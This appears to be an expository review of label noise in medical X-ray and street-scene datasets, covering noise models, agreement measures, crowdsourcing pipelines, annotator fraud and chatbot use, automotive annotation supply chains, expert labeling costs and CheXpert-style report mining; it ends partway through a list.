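# Label Noise from Crowdsourcing and Costly Experts in Medical and Driving Data

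## Labels, reference standards and the kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the labels that a correct process would have given. It matters for medical and driving software because developers build much of that software by supervised learning. They collect many inputs, such as images, and label each one with the answer they want. A training program runs each input through a model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. After many repetitions, the model can label new images. The developers score it on a separate test set, which has its own labels. The training program has no access to the patient or the street, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one.

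In a simple case, the label for a chest X-ray is either "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. Labeling a street image takes more work, because for each pedestrian someone has to draw a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is, and then choose a class for it. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels, whether a crowd worker, an employee of an annotation firm, a trainee doctor or a specialist.

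Good labels are expensive, so developers distribute the work over crowdsourcing platforms, where many low-paid people each complete short tasks, or, where the task calls for a doctor, replace most of the doctor's time with something cheaper. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 papers, describes the usual substitutes: software that extracts labels from text, crowd workers, and "pseudo-labels" assigned to the remaining images by a model trained on a few expert labels. It identifies the difficulty of diagnosis as the primary source of noise, so paying for experts does not remove the problem.

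### A label as a measurement

A label records what somebody concluded on one occasion, and like any measurement it has an error rate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychometrics:

observed label = true label + error

error = item effect + annotator effect + occasion effect

For a yes-or-no label, the sum of the item, annotator and occasion effects is best read as a tendency toward the wrong answer. The item effect comes from the image. For example, a thin pneumothorax hidden behind a rib misleads good readers as well as bad ones. The annotator effect is a stable habit, such as regularly mistaking a fold of skin for the edge of a lung. The occasion effect covers fatigue and distraction, so the same reader might get the same film right the next morning. Combining labels from several people tends to average out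 their separate habits and lapses, but not the item effect, which biases all of them in the same direction.

Nobody can look up the true label. To call a label wrong, researchers need other labels that they have agreed to treat as correct, and these form the reference standard. Machine-learning papers also call it ground truth, which is a grander name than it deserves: as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out, the true value of an item may be unknown or contested, and expert labels usually stand in for it. For *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three specialist chest radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience each read 420 X-rays for 14 conditions. The researchers took the majority vote, the label that most annotators chose, as the reference standard. Three independent labels per item make a redundancy of three. Other teams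 use adjudication, in which the experts discuss their disagreements or a more senior reader settles them. (Harvey and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any way of fixing the final label.)

The 420 films came from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released. Its original labels are report-mined, meaning that software extracted them from radiologists' written reports and nobody looked at the images again. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* describes the 5,302 images labeled "pneumothorax" as a mixture of films with and without the condition. Before training their own model, the researchers had two emergency physicians go through these images in random order and pick out 1,000 that did show a pneumothorax.

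Label noise can be measured when the same image has both a cheap label and a reference standard. A board of radiologists re-read about 30,000 of the NIH X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* pairs their readings with the original labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares report-mined labels from part of CheXpert, another X-ray collection, with the majority vote of five radiologists. The radiologists' own mistakes affect any such measurement. If they misread an X-ray, a correct cheap label is counted as an error.

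### Measures of accuracy and agreement

A confusion matrix is a table of how often an annotator gives each label to items of each true class. Suppose that one annotator labels 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax according to the reference standard (the numbers are invented):

| | Labelled "pneumothorax" | Labelled "no pneumothorax" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
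| Pneumothorax absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The annotator is right 93.5% of the time, but labeling every film "no pneumothorax" would be right 90% of the time. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are more informative than accuracy here. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that the annotator found, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of positive labels that are right, which is 80 of 125, or 64%. Both measures also apply to a model's output.

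Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the table Po is 0.935 and Pe is 0.80, so kappa is about 0.68. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes two uses of kappa: agreement with a gold standard measures validity, and agreement between two raters measures reliability. When a finding is rare, kappa can be low even though raters agree on nearly every case. Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 films and both mark the same 10 as positive, while each marks another 10 that the other does not. They agree on 98% of the films, yet kappa is only 0.49. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* attributes this to the chance term, which is calculated as if raters were always guessing, so they get no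 credit for correctly recognising that most cases are alike. A low kappa for an uncommon disease is therefore weak evidence of careless reading.

Object detectors need a different score because an image contains no countable set of "non-pedestrians" to classify correctly. A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence value. Plotting positive predictive value against sensitivity at each confidence cut-off, from highest to lowest, gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it.

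### Random, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Under random noise, also called symmetric or class-independent noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the usual definition for K classes, in which a label flips with probability ε and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely to replace it. Workers who click at random would produce something like this. This noise still harms rare classes most. At a rate of 10% in the 1,000 X-rays, it would flip the labels of 10 of the 100 real cases and 90 of the 900 others, so half of the 180 X-rays then labelled "pneumothorax" would be mislabelled.

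Class-dependent noise has error rates that differ by true class. The annotator in the table misses 20% of real cases and invents a pneumothorax in 5% of the other films. The rows of the table, each divided by its total, describe such noise completely, and researchers call the result a noise transition matrix. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, write out what follows for two classes:

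share labelled positive = (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × true share + false-alarm rate

With a true share of 10%, this gives 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 12.5%, which matches the 125 films in the table. The two rates must add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the true share drops out of the equation and the labels carry no information about the disease.

Instance-dependent noise varies with the item itself. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a blurry X-ray, which an annotator is more likely to mislabel than a clear one. Suppose that 50 of the 100 pneumothoraces are large and 50 small, and that the annotator misses one large one and 19 small ones. The confusion matrix is the same as before, with 20 misses in 100, but the miss rate is 2% for large cases and 38% for small ones. A model trained on these labels would get the least accurate labels for the cases that are hardest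 to find.

Most methods for handling label noise assume that errors don't depend on the individual item. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes this to the complexity of modelling errors that do. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls the class-dependent assumption standard and adds that it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items. The assumption is a simplification for X-rays and street scenes, where blur, distance and partly hidden objects affect how often people err.

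### Errors in bounding boxes

A box can go wrong in more ways than a single word can. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, distinguish four errors:

- a missing label: a pedestrian is in the image and has no box;
- a misclassified box: the position is right and the class is wrong, as when a cyclist has the label "pedestrian";
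- a misplaced box: the class is right and the rectangle fits badly;
- an invented box: the rectangle encloses only background.

*Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) uses the same four kinds of error and assigns each its own repair: add a box, change the class, move the edges, or delete the box. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), which compares existing datasets with fresh annotations, counts only the first three. A reviewer who checks only the existing boxes will not find missing labels.

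Whether a box is misplaced depends on its overlap with the correct box, measured as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. If a pedestrian's correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a box of the same size placed 10 pixels to the side shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. For a more distant pedestrian, whose box is 16 pixels wide and 40 tall, the same shift gives 240 over 1,040, or 0.23. Schubert and colleagues created misplaced boxes artificially, keeping their overlap with the originals between 0.4 and 0.7.

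The same quantity determines whether a detector has found an object. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) explains that a predicted box counts as a hit if its overlap with a reference box passes a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive, and a reference box without a match is a miss. With a 10-pixel annotation error, a perfect detection of the near pedestrian would therefore still count as a hit, but a perfect detection of the far one would count as both a false positive and a miss.

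### Mistakes and ambiguous items

Often nobody can determine an item's true label from the image, although the discussion so far has assumed that a careful person could. Overlooking a pedestrian in clear view is a mistake, but an annotator who does everything right may still disagree with the next one about whether a dark smear forty metres away is a person or a post.

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, find two sources of such disagreement in street images. The first is the image itself, where objects may be blurred, poorly lit, distant or partly hidden. The second is the labelling guide, which can leave some cases unclear. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and someone riding it is a rider, but a cyclist waiting at a red light could be either. A common rule is to label anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. This settles many cases,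 but annotators can't apply it when a parked car hides the feet. Adding more rules would settle more cases, until there were too many for annotators to remember.

Harvey and colleagues use three narrower terms. "Ambiguity" means that the instructions leave the answer open, "impossibility" means that the data leave it open, and "error" means that the annotator did not follow the instructions. The distinction matters because retraining annotators helps with errors, while unclear instructions need rewriting and an undecidable image may have to be removed from the dataset. They cite research in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not make an unclear task clearer.

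One recorded label cannot separate these cases. Schwirten and colleagues score ambiguity from the answers to the question of whether the object is a human being, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as options. Their formula simplifies to

ambiguity = 1 − |number of "yes" − number of "no"| / number of annotators

If eleven people split ten to one, the score is 0.18 and the odd answer is probably a slip. If they split six to five, the score is 0.91. With a single annotator, the score is always 0, so every item looks clear, including the smear. Penquitt and colleagues therefore collected at least eleven answers per object and combined them into a soft label, which gives a probability for each class.

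Redundancy also has a limit, because annotators can agree and still be wrong. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can all misread the concept in the same way, and eleven non-specialists may all overlook the same faint lung edge. Showing that they were wrong takes better evidence, such as a CT scan of the same chest or, for the smear, the next few seconds of video.

### Errors in training labels and in test labels

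A wrong training label can change what a model learns, while a wrong test label changes only its measured score. Suppose a flawless model flags exactly the 100 real cases among the 1,000 X-rays, and its developers score it against the annotator's labels in the table. The model has flagged 80 of the 125 films labelled positive, so its measured sensitivity is 64%. Its measured positive predictive value is 80%, because only 80 of the 100 films it flagged are labelled positive. Both figures should be 100%. Missing boxes have the same effect in object detection. Schubert and colleagues reproduce a test image from Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, in which two boats have boxes and several others in plain view have none. A detector that finds all the boats is given a false positive for each one without a box.

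Developers often produce training and test labels by the same process, so both sets contain the same kinds of errors. If the annotators overlooked small pneumothoraces, for example, a model that learned to miss them too gets a higher test score than it would if it detected them.

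## How a crowdsourcing platform makes labels and where errors enter

Annotation firms and crowdsourcing platforms divide labeling into small jobs and give each job to a different person. Errors can enter at every division. Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen records an image of a city street. Two people are walking along the pavement, a woman is riding an electric scooter, and a parked van hides most of a man who is about to cross. The company developing the driving software wants a box and a class for each of them.

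### Guidelines and short tasks

Labeling starts with a list of classes and a written guide. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) gives typical rules, such as that a pedestrian has both feet on the ground and a motorcyclist has both feet on the vehicle. The rules become multiple-choice questions, such as whether the object in the image is a pedestrian, with the options "yes", "no" and "can't solve".

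The woman on the scooter fits neither rule. If the guide doesn't mention scooters, some annotators will call her a pedestrian and others a rider, so her label will depend on who gets the task. If the guide puts scooters in a class the developer didn't intend, every annotator will make the same mistake and their labels will agree perfectly. The class list can also be missing classes. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed a head of research whose team had used an American class list with no trams in it. Some well-known datasets have no published guide. When Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four well-known datasets, they found no explicit rules for KITTI (street scenes) or COCO (everyday photographs) and had to infer rules from the existing labels.

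Next, the platform turns the image into tasks. Penquitt and colleagues used three, and recorded how long each took on KITTI and on Cityscapes, another street collection:

| Task | Annotators | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search one image for one class and put a point on each object | 3 per image and class | 3.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Draw a box round one point, or check an existing box | 2 per point | 7.3 s | 11.6 s |
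| Choose the class of one boxed object | at least 11 per box | 2.0 s | 1.7 s |

On KITTI, an object that gets two box tasks and eleven class answers takes about 33 seconds of annotators' time, and searching an image for all seven classes takes another 73 seconds. An image with eight objects thus takes between five and six minutes. The annotators received €4.50 an hour, so labeling that image costs about 42 cents, not counting expert review or extra answers for difficult objects. Simple yes-or-no questions take less time, about one second each for the annotators in *Minority Reports*.

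A man behind a van is most likely to be missed in the search task, where annotators mark each object with a point. Annotators draw boxes only around marked objects, so if all three searchers overlook him, he will have no label unless a later reviewer notices him. Penquitt and colleagues therefore told annotators to mark anything doubtful and let others check it. They also showed each annotator the points that earlier ones had placed, which saves work but means the three searches are not independent.

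Splitting the work also creates an error that a single careful annotator would rarely make. If one person marks a van as a van and another marks it as a car, the van gets two points and then two boxes, so it appears in the data as two vehicles in the same place. Experts had to go through pairs of overlapping boxes, starting with the most similar, and merge the duplicates by hand.

### Recruitment, assignment and pay

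Penquitt and colleagues bought 5,000 hours of work from a crowdsourcing provider in India. Liao and colleagues used a professional annotation platform whose annotators chose their own hours. In the car industry, specialist firms often label images to a carmaker's or larger supplier's requirements. Academic researchers also hire people directly through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which are the source of much of the published evidence on careless work.

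On these marketplaces, employers usually screen people by their record. For a labeling job in September 2025, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) required Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Many employers also add test questions with known answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of text labeling, took its four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. This sensibly avoids failing anyone over a debatable answer, but such questions mainly catch people who have not understood the task. They give little indication of how someone will label ambiguous cases, such as a man mostly hidden behind a van.

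The platform then assigns tasks at random, so one poor annotator's mistakes spread across the whole dataset instead of clustering in one city or drive. If the dataset includes only the final labels, nobody can trace those mistakes to the annotator.

Pay affects how carefully people work. Mechanical Turk pays per completed task, which gives people a reason to hurry, as *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) notes. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes the same point about payment per answer. Hourly pay weakens this incentive, although people may still work fast. Penquitt and colleagues allowed 600 seconds for a package of 30 class questions, about ten times what the annotators needed on average, so the time limit can't explain their speed.

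Finally, the platform combines the repeated answers, usually by majority vote, and someone may review the result. Khetan and colleagues report that each item typically gets three to five labels. If six of eleven annotators call the half-hidden man a pedestrian and five press "can't solve", a dataset that stores only the winning class records him the same way as people in plain view. Review might catch some errors, but a researcher interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that the volume of driving data makes manual review uneconomic.

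### Why annotators disagree

Liao and colleagues measured what makes an annotator disagree with the majority. They took images from two collections filmed from cars in Europe, EuroCity Persons and the Zenseact Open Dataset, and had people answer questions about crops, small cut-outs that each show one object. Annotators answered six questions about each of the 32,741 EuroCity crops, which made 196,446 tasks. The questions included whether the object was a human being, was on a bicycle, or was a statue or mannequin. For the 16,000 Zenseact crops, which show pedestrians and cyclists, the only question was whether the object was a pedestrian. Altogether the annotators gave about 1.2 million answers.

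A "minority report" is any answer that differs from the majority vote, or any "can't solve" answer. Minority reports made up 4.2% of answers on EuroCity and 5.2% on Zenseact. Neither figure is an error rate, partly because both include annotators who declined to guess. "Can't solve" answers made up about three in ten minority reports on EuroCity and nearly nine in ten on Zenseact, where they were 4.6% of all answers. Also, when most annotators make the same mistake, the measure counts their answers as correct and the right answer as a minority report.

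To separate the causes, Liao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each crop and each annotator its own effect on the odds of a minority report. The table shows how much the odds rise for a crop or an annotator one standard deviation worse than average, calculated from their estimates:

| | EuroCity Persons | Zenseact |
|---|---|---|
| More ambiguous crop | 3.5 times | 12.7 times |
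| Less reliable annotator | 3.3 times | 5.2 times |

If the chance of a minority report is 5%, multiplying the odds by 12.7 raises it to 40%, and multiplying them by 3.3 raises it to 15%. The wording of the task also affects the odds. On EuroCity, they were about 16 times as high for the question about bicycles as for the one about reflections in windows or mirrors.

Liao and colleagues conclude that knowing the crop improves predictions more than knowing the annotator, but the evidence for this order is mixed. They tested the predictions on the same answers they had used to fit the model, which favors crop effects because the model estimates tens of thousands of those and fewer than a hundred annotator effects. Annotators explain slightly more than crops in both datasets by another of their measures, which compares how well each model fits the data. The study does establish that both matter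 a great deal. "Skill" may also be too narrow a word for the differences between annotators, since someone who presses "can't solve" whenever in doubt counts as unreliable in this study.

The third cause that they name is fatigue, and the support for it is weaker. They recorded how long each person had worked without a break of at least ten minutes. In the full EuroCity model, the effect of t hours of continuous work is

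odds after t hours = odds at the start × 0.542^t × 1.212^(t²)

The odds fall by almost 40% over the first hour and a half, return to their starting level after a little over three hours, and are 87% higher after four. But the median session lasted only 41 minutes, so most sessions ended while the odds were still falling, which looks more like warming up than tiring. On Zenseact, working time had no significant effect once the model accounted for differences between crops and annotators. Fatigue may well impair people who label for half a day without stopping, but it probably explains little of the disagreement in these two datasets.

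The same study estimates which planned answers are likely to end up in the minority, so that a platform can cancel them and save money. It also finds that disagreement clusters on particular images and people, which is more useful for understanding label quality. Such label noise is instance-dependent, so a single error rate for the whole dataset describes it badly.

### Suggested classes and machine-made pre-labels

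In the class task of Penquitt and colleagues, annotators saw a suggested class. If someone had placed a point while searching for cups, later annotators were asked whether the box contained a cup, and could accept "cup" or choose another class. To test whether the suggestion changed the answers, the researchers had eleven people label random samples of 1,000 objects without it. They also mixed objects of all classes together so that annotators would not get into the habit of giving the same answer.

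| Objects | Chose the class without a suggestion | Chose it with the suggestion | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The suggestion had a strong effect on kitchen objects but none in the expected direction on KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. For example, an annotator might accept "bowl" for a wide cup but would be less likely to accept "tram" for a pedestrian. A statistical correction applied afterwards reduced the excess for kitchen objects from 16.8 points to 7.2. Leaving out the suggestion would avoid the bias, but annotators took about twice as long without it.

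Many developers now save time by having a model draw and classify boxes, called pre-labels, which people then only check. Penquitt and colleagues did not test pre-labels, since the suggestions in their study came from other annotators, but the same tendency to accept a plausible answer would apply. If 40% of people would choose the suggested class unaided, a shift of 17 points would raise that to 57%, a majority. More annotators would not help, because all of them see the same suggestion.

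The danger seems modest for ordinary cars and pedestrians, judging by the street figures. It should be greatest for objects that are hard to classify, such as the scooter rider, and a model is also most likely to get these wrong. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had trusted automated tools too much and "rubber-stamped" the tools' labels. The resulting errors are hard to find later because the data record the labels as checked by a person.

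### Careless work, fraud and chatbot answers

Some workers label items without looking at them. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a Mechanical Turk job in which several of the busiest workers labeled Reddit posts without reading them, some choosing at random and others following a fixed pattern. Agreement between annotators in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.75 and 0.71, below the 0.80 that the researchers expected. Researchers often use a simplified model in which every worker is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who answers at random. This model leaves out workers who follow a fixed pattern.

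All of these workers had passed a filter requiring an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The filter failed because many employers don't reject bad work, fearing retaliation on sites where workers review employers, so a cheat can keep a high approval rate. The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority. They threw out the labels of anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time and had those posts labeled again. For later batches, they admitted only people who had labeled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority at least half the time.

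Such a score catches random clicking, but it can miss people who always give the same answer if that answer is much more common than the rest. On Zenseact, 94% of all answers were "yes", so someone who pressed "yes" every time would probably have matched the majority more often than the average honest annotator. The resulting errors would all fall on the few crops that do not show a pedestrian. Attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can answer, offer some protection. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* included one in every set of ten questions and also discarded the work of people who always chose the same option.

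Since about 2023, employers have also had to deal with workers who use chatbots. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. From these records and participants' own admissions, they suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. Both groups had approval rates above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together or that one person ran several accounts. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another group of Mechanical Turk workers, suspected use was lower, at 27.5% or more, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that required an explanation.

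Employers find this hard to police. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed chatbot text, and nearly two thirds of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a warning sign. But the suspected chatbot users in the drone survey were no faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

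All these figures concern written answers and provide little direct evidence about boxes and classes in street images. An annotator who can answer a question in one second gains nothing by pasting the picture into a chatbot. Annotators have more reason to use a machine when a label takes longer or when software can do the clicking unattended. The machine's answer would not necessarily be worse. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers each labeled 20 texts from published studies, and they agreed less with the human reference labels than language models did. But the employer is paying for independent opinions. If five of eleven annotators consult the same model, their answers share its mistakes, and the vote looks more convincing than it should.

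### Errors in the automotive supply chain

So far the errors have come from the annotators, the images and the design of the tasks. For commercial driving data, the customer's organization is another source. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutions in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of driving software and an annotation firm. From more than 50 hours of recordings, the researchers derived 18 types of error:

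| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; omitted edge cases; selection bias; poorly synchronized or calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | wrong class; bounding-box errors; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias-driven errors |
| Consistency | disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators' ignorance of the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of common standards; labels that do not line up across cameras, radar and laser scanners |

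Only some of these, such as a wrong class, are label errors that can be found in the data. Others, such as an ambiguous instruction, are causes of those errors. The links between the causes and the errors are the most useful part of the study.

Ambiguous instructions are one source of label errors. A perception expert at an annotation firm complained of guides that run to 140 pages and said that customers' instructions often needed simplifying. Even a long guide can be unclear. In one project, annotators had to mark the "relevant" pedestrians, but the guide never strictly defined the word. One annotator might draw a box around someone standing at the kerb while another doesn't, even though both have followed the guide. Similar people at similar kerbs are then labeled sometimes as pedestrians and sometimes as background. A model trained on these images learns from contradictory labels, and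 its developers may have to pay for the images to be labeled again.

Label errors can also start before annotation, when requirements are passed along. A carmaker gives its requirements to a supplier, which passes them to an annotation firm to turn into instructions. According to one interviewee, the requirements may be incomplete or altered by the time they arrive. Keeping the work in-house does not solve this, because colleagues tend to explain details in meetings and then forget them. If two annotation firms receive different versions, each may produce a consistent dataset, and the conflict appears only when someone combines the datasets. A shared written record of each decision would help more with this problem than better annotators would.

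Such errors persist without feedback. A quality expert said that teams repeated their mistakes because they had no chance to adjust during the work. Suppose an annotation firm draws every box slightly too small. The developer of a collision-avoidance system would object, since underestimating an object's size is dangerous, but may not look closely until the whole batch is finished and the error is in thousands of images. Annotators might have noticed the problem if they had known what the boxes were for, and one machine-learning expert reported that they often ask for this information.

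The interviews explain how errors arise, but not how common each type is. The researchers kept the topics that came up more than three times, so the list reflects what experts talk about and would omit any error that nobody in the chain had noticed. Four practitioners later reviewed the list and found it useful, and a carmaker's safety expert compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that engineers already use for mechanical parts.

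## What expert labels cost and what is used in their place

Few people can recognize a small pneumothorax, whereas most adults can recognize a pedestrian. The people who can read medical images are usually busy with patients, and Bangert, Moon and colleagues point out in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective* (2021) that a radiologist who spends a day labeling images loses a day of clinical work. Developers of medical software therefore have to pay for expert time that hospitals also want.

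### Expert pay and reading time

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to assess AI systems, lists pay of $130 to $180 an hour for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology on its recruitment page, *Healthcare & Clinical Experts*. These figures are only a rough guide to the price of reading X-rays, because the page gives no rate for radiologists and the work is largely judging AI answers and writing better ones. They are still about thirty times the €4.50 an hour that the crowd annotators of street images received.

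Reading times are harder to find. In *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists copied 14 items from each of 2,923 CT reports into a form. This took them about 40 seconds per report, without looking at a scan. One minute to examine a plain X-ray and record a few findings is thus a plausible assumption, though not a measured figure. For a dataset of 100,000 X-rays with three readers each, it gives:

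100,000 images × 3 readers × 1 minute = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours

5,000 hours × $150 = $750,000

The total would be $650,000 at Mercor's lowest rate for these specialties and $900,000 at its highest. Neither figure includes the cost of recruitment, training, software or the time experts spend settling disagreements.

Drawing costs far more. Bangert and colleagues put the time for outlining a structure at 2 to 15 minutes per image in simple cases, and the time for checking an existing outline at 10 to 20 seconds. With the same three readers and the same pay:

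| Task | Time per image and reader | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record findings | 1 minute | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| Outline, fast | 2 minutes | 10,000 | $1.5 million |
| Outline, typical | 10 minutes | 50,000 | $7.5 million |
| Outline, slow | 15 minutes | 75,000 | $11.25 million |
| Check an existing outline | 20 seconds | 1,667 | $250,000 |

Bangert and colleagues calculate that the ten-minute version would take one person 24 years. They propose that experts outline a tenth of the images, train a model on those, and check the model's outlines for the rest. That would take 6,500 hours and cost $975,000. The saving depends on reviewers really checking each outline in 20 seconds, and there is some reason to doubt that they would, because crowd workers accepted suggested classes for kitchen objects.

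A company can also have its own doctors label the data. *A Radiologist's Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs*, an account of several annotation projects, describes in-house labeling as cheaper than outsourcing and easier to correct, but too slow for large datasets. Annotation firms can supply anyone from general annotators to subspecialists. According to the article, a qualified physician should sign off all labels, whoever makes them, to meet the standards of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so companies still have to pay for some expert time.

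### Single experts, trainees and crowds

The simplest way to save money is to use one reader instead of three, which cuts the cost of labeling the 100,000 X-rays to $250,000, but the labels then reflect that reader's habits. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 people at one organization who worked on AI for eye disease, radiology, pathology and skin disease. All the teams had trouble with disagreement between labelers. In one project, doctors used photographs of the retina to rate the risk of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on a four-point scale. One photograph received all four ratings, and a single reader's rating would not have shown that it was difficult.

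Doctors disagree partly because they do different work. A doctor who screens apparently healthy people may report anything doubtful, because a missed disease could go untreated, while a specialist who treats advanced disease may care more about avoiding needless interventions. Either threshold can be right in its own clinic, but if the two doctors split a dataset, similar borderline images get different labels depending on who read them.

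Experts also bring habits that conflict with the labeling protocol. A clinical specialist on the glaucoma work told Freeman and colleagues that the best labeler was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. This person thought that people outside the field follow the written guidelines, while experts rely on intuition and tend to disregard them. Some labelers recorded only the most serious problem in an image with several. This makes sense in a clinic, where the most serious problem determines the treatment, but it leaves unlabeled the milder disease that a screening model needs to learn.

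The labeling task can be unfamiliar even to a very experienced doctor. A doctor assessing glaucoma in a clinic would also have the patient's age, family history, eye pressure and visual field tests, but the labelers had only a photograph. Small changes in the question could also shift their answers. One clinical specialist expected "Can [condition] be ruled out?" to catch more disease than a question about how confident the doctor was that it might be present.

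Unclear instructions waste money faster with experts than with crowd workers. A pathology manager discovered after labeling that half the experts had interpreted a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the dataset useless. Losing half the labels in the example above would waste $375,000. The teams had since learned to try out their guidelines on a small batch, measure agreement, ask the labelers about the cases on which they differed, and revise the guidelines. The glaucoma team also made doctors answer questions about 11 features of the optic nerve before giving an overall risk, to keep them from going straight to a first impression. Teams then tested new labelers on images with known answers and had them retake the tests until they got everything right.

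Medical training did not prevent careless work either. One team secretly mixed images with known answers into the labeling work and found a labeler who worked much faster than the rest and marked almost every image as healthy. Because disease was rare, this person's accuracy was not dramatically lower than anyone else's, but their sensitivity was close to zero, meaning they missed almost all the diseased images. The other three teams did not check for this, mainly because images with reliable answers were hard and expensive to get, so they could have had a similar labeler without knowing it. Like the interviews in the car industry, these four cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

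Trainees and doctors from other specialties are a cheaper alternative to specialists. The optometrist's success suggests they can do well when a guide spells out what to look for. They are probably at a greater disadvantage with signs that are hard to describe, such as a faint lung edge behind a rib. *A Radiologist's Perspective* recommends the relevant specialist for difficult medical images, on the grounds that correcting bad annotations takes longer than making good ones.

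Crowds are even cheaper. Paying eleven crowd workers €4.50 an hour to each study all 100,000 X-rays for a full minute per image would cost €82,500. Eleven labels per image provide plenty of redundancy, but they don't help when all the workers overlook a subtle finding. Crowd accuracy varies greatly with the task, and some medical tasks don't suit crowds at all.

### How software extracts labels from reports

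Report mining avoids paying for a new reading, because a radiologist has already examined the X-ray for the patient's doctor. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, used it to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Their program uses only the "Impression", the part of the report in which the radiologist summarizes the main findings, and works in three stages:

1. **Find mentions.** The program searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled, covering the various ways of naming each finding.
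2. **Classify each mention.** It analyzes the grammar of the sentence and applies three sets of rules in order: one for uncertainty, one for negation, and another for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. **Combine the mentions.** A single positive mention makes the finding positive for the whole report. Failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. A finding that the radiologist did not mention gets a blank.

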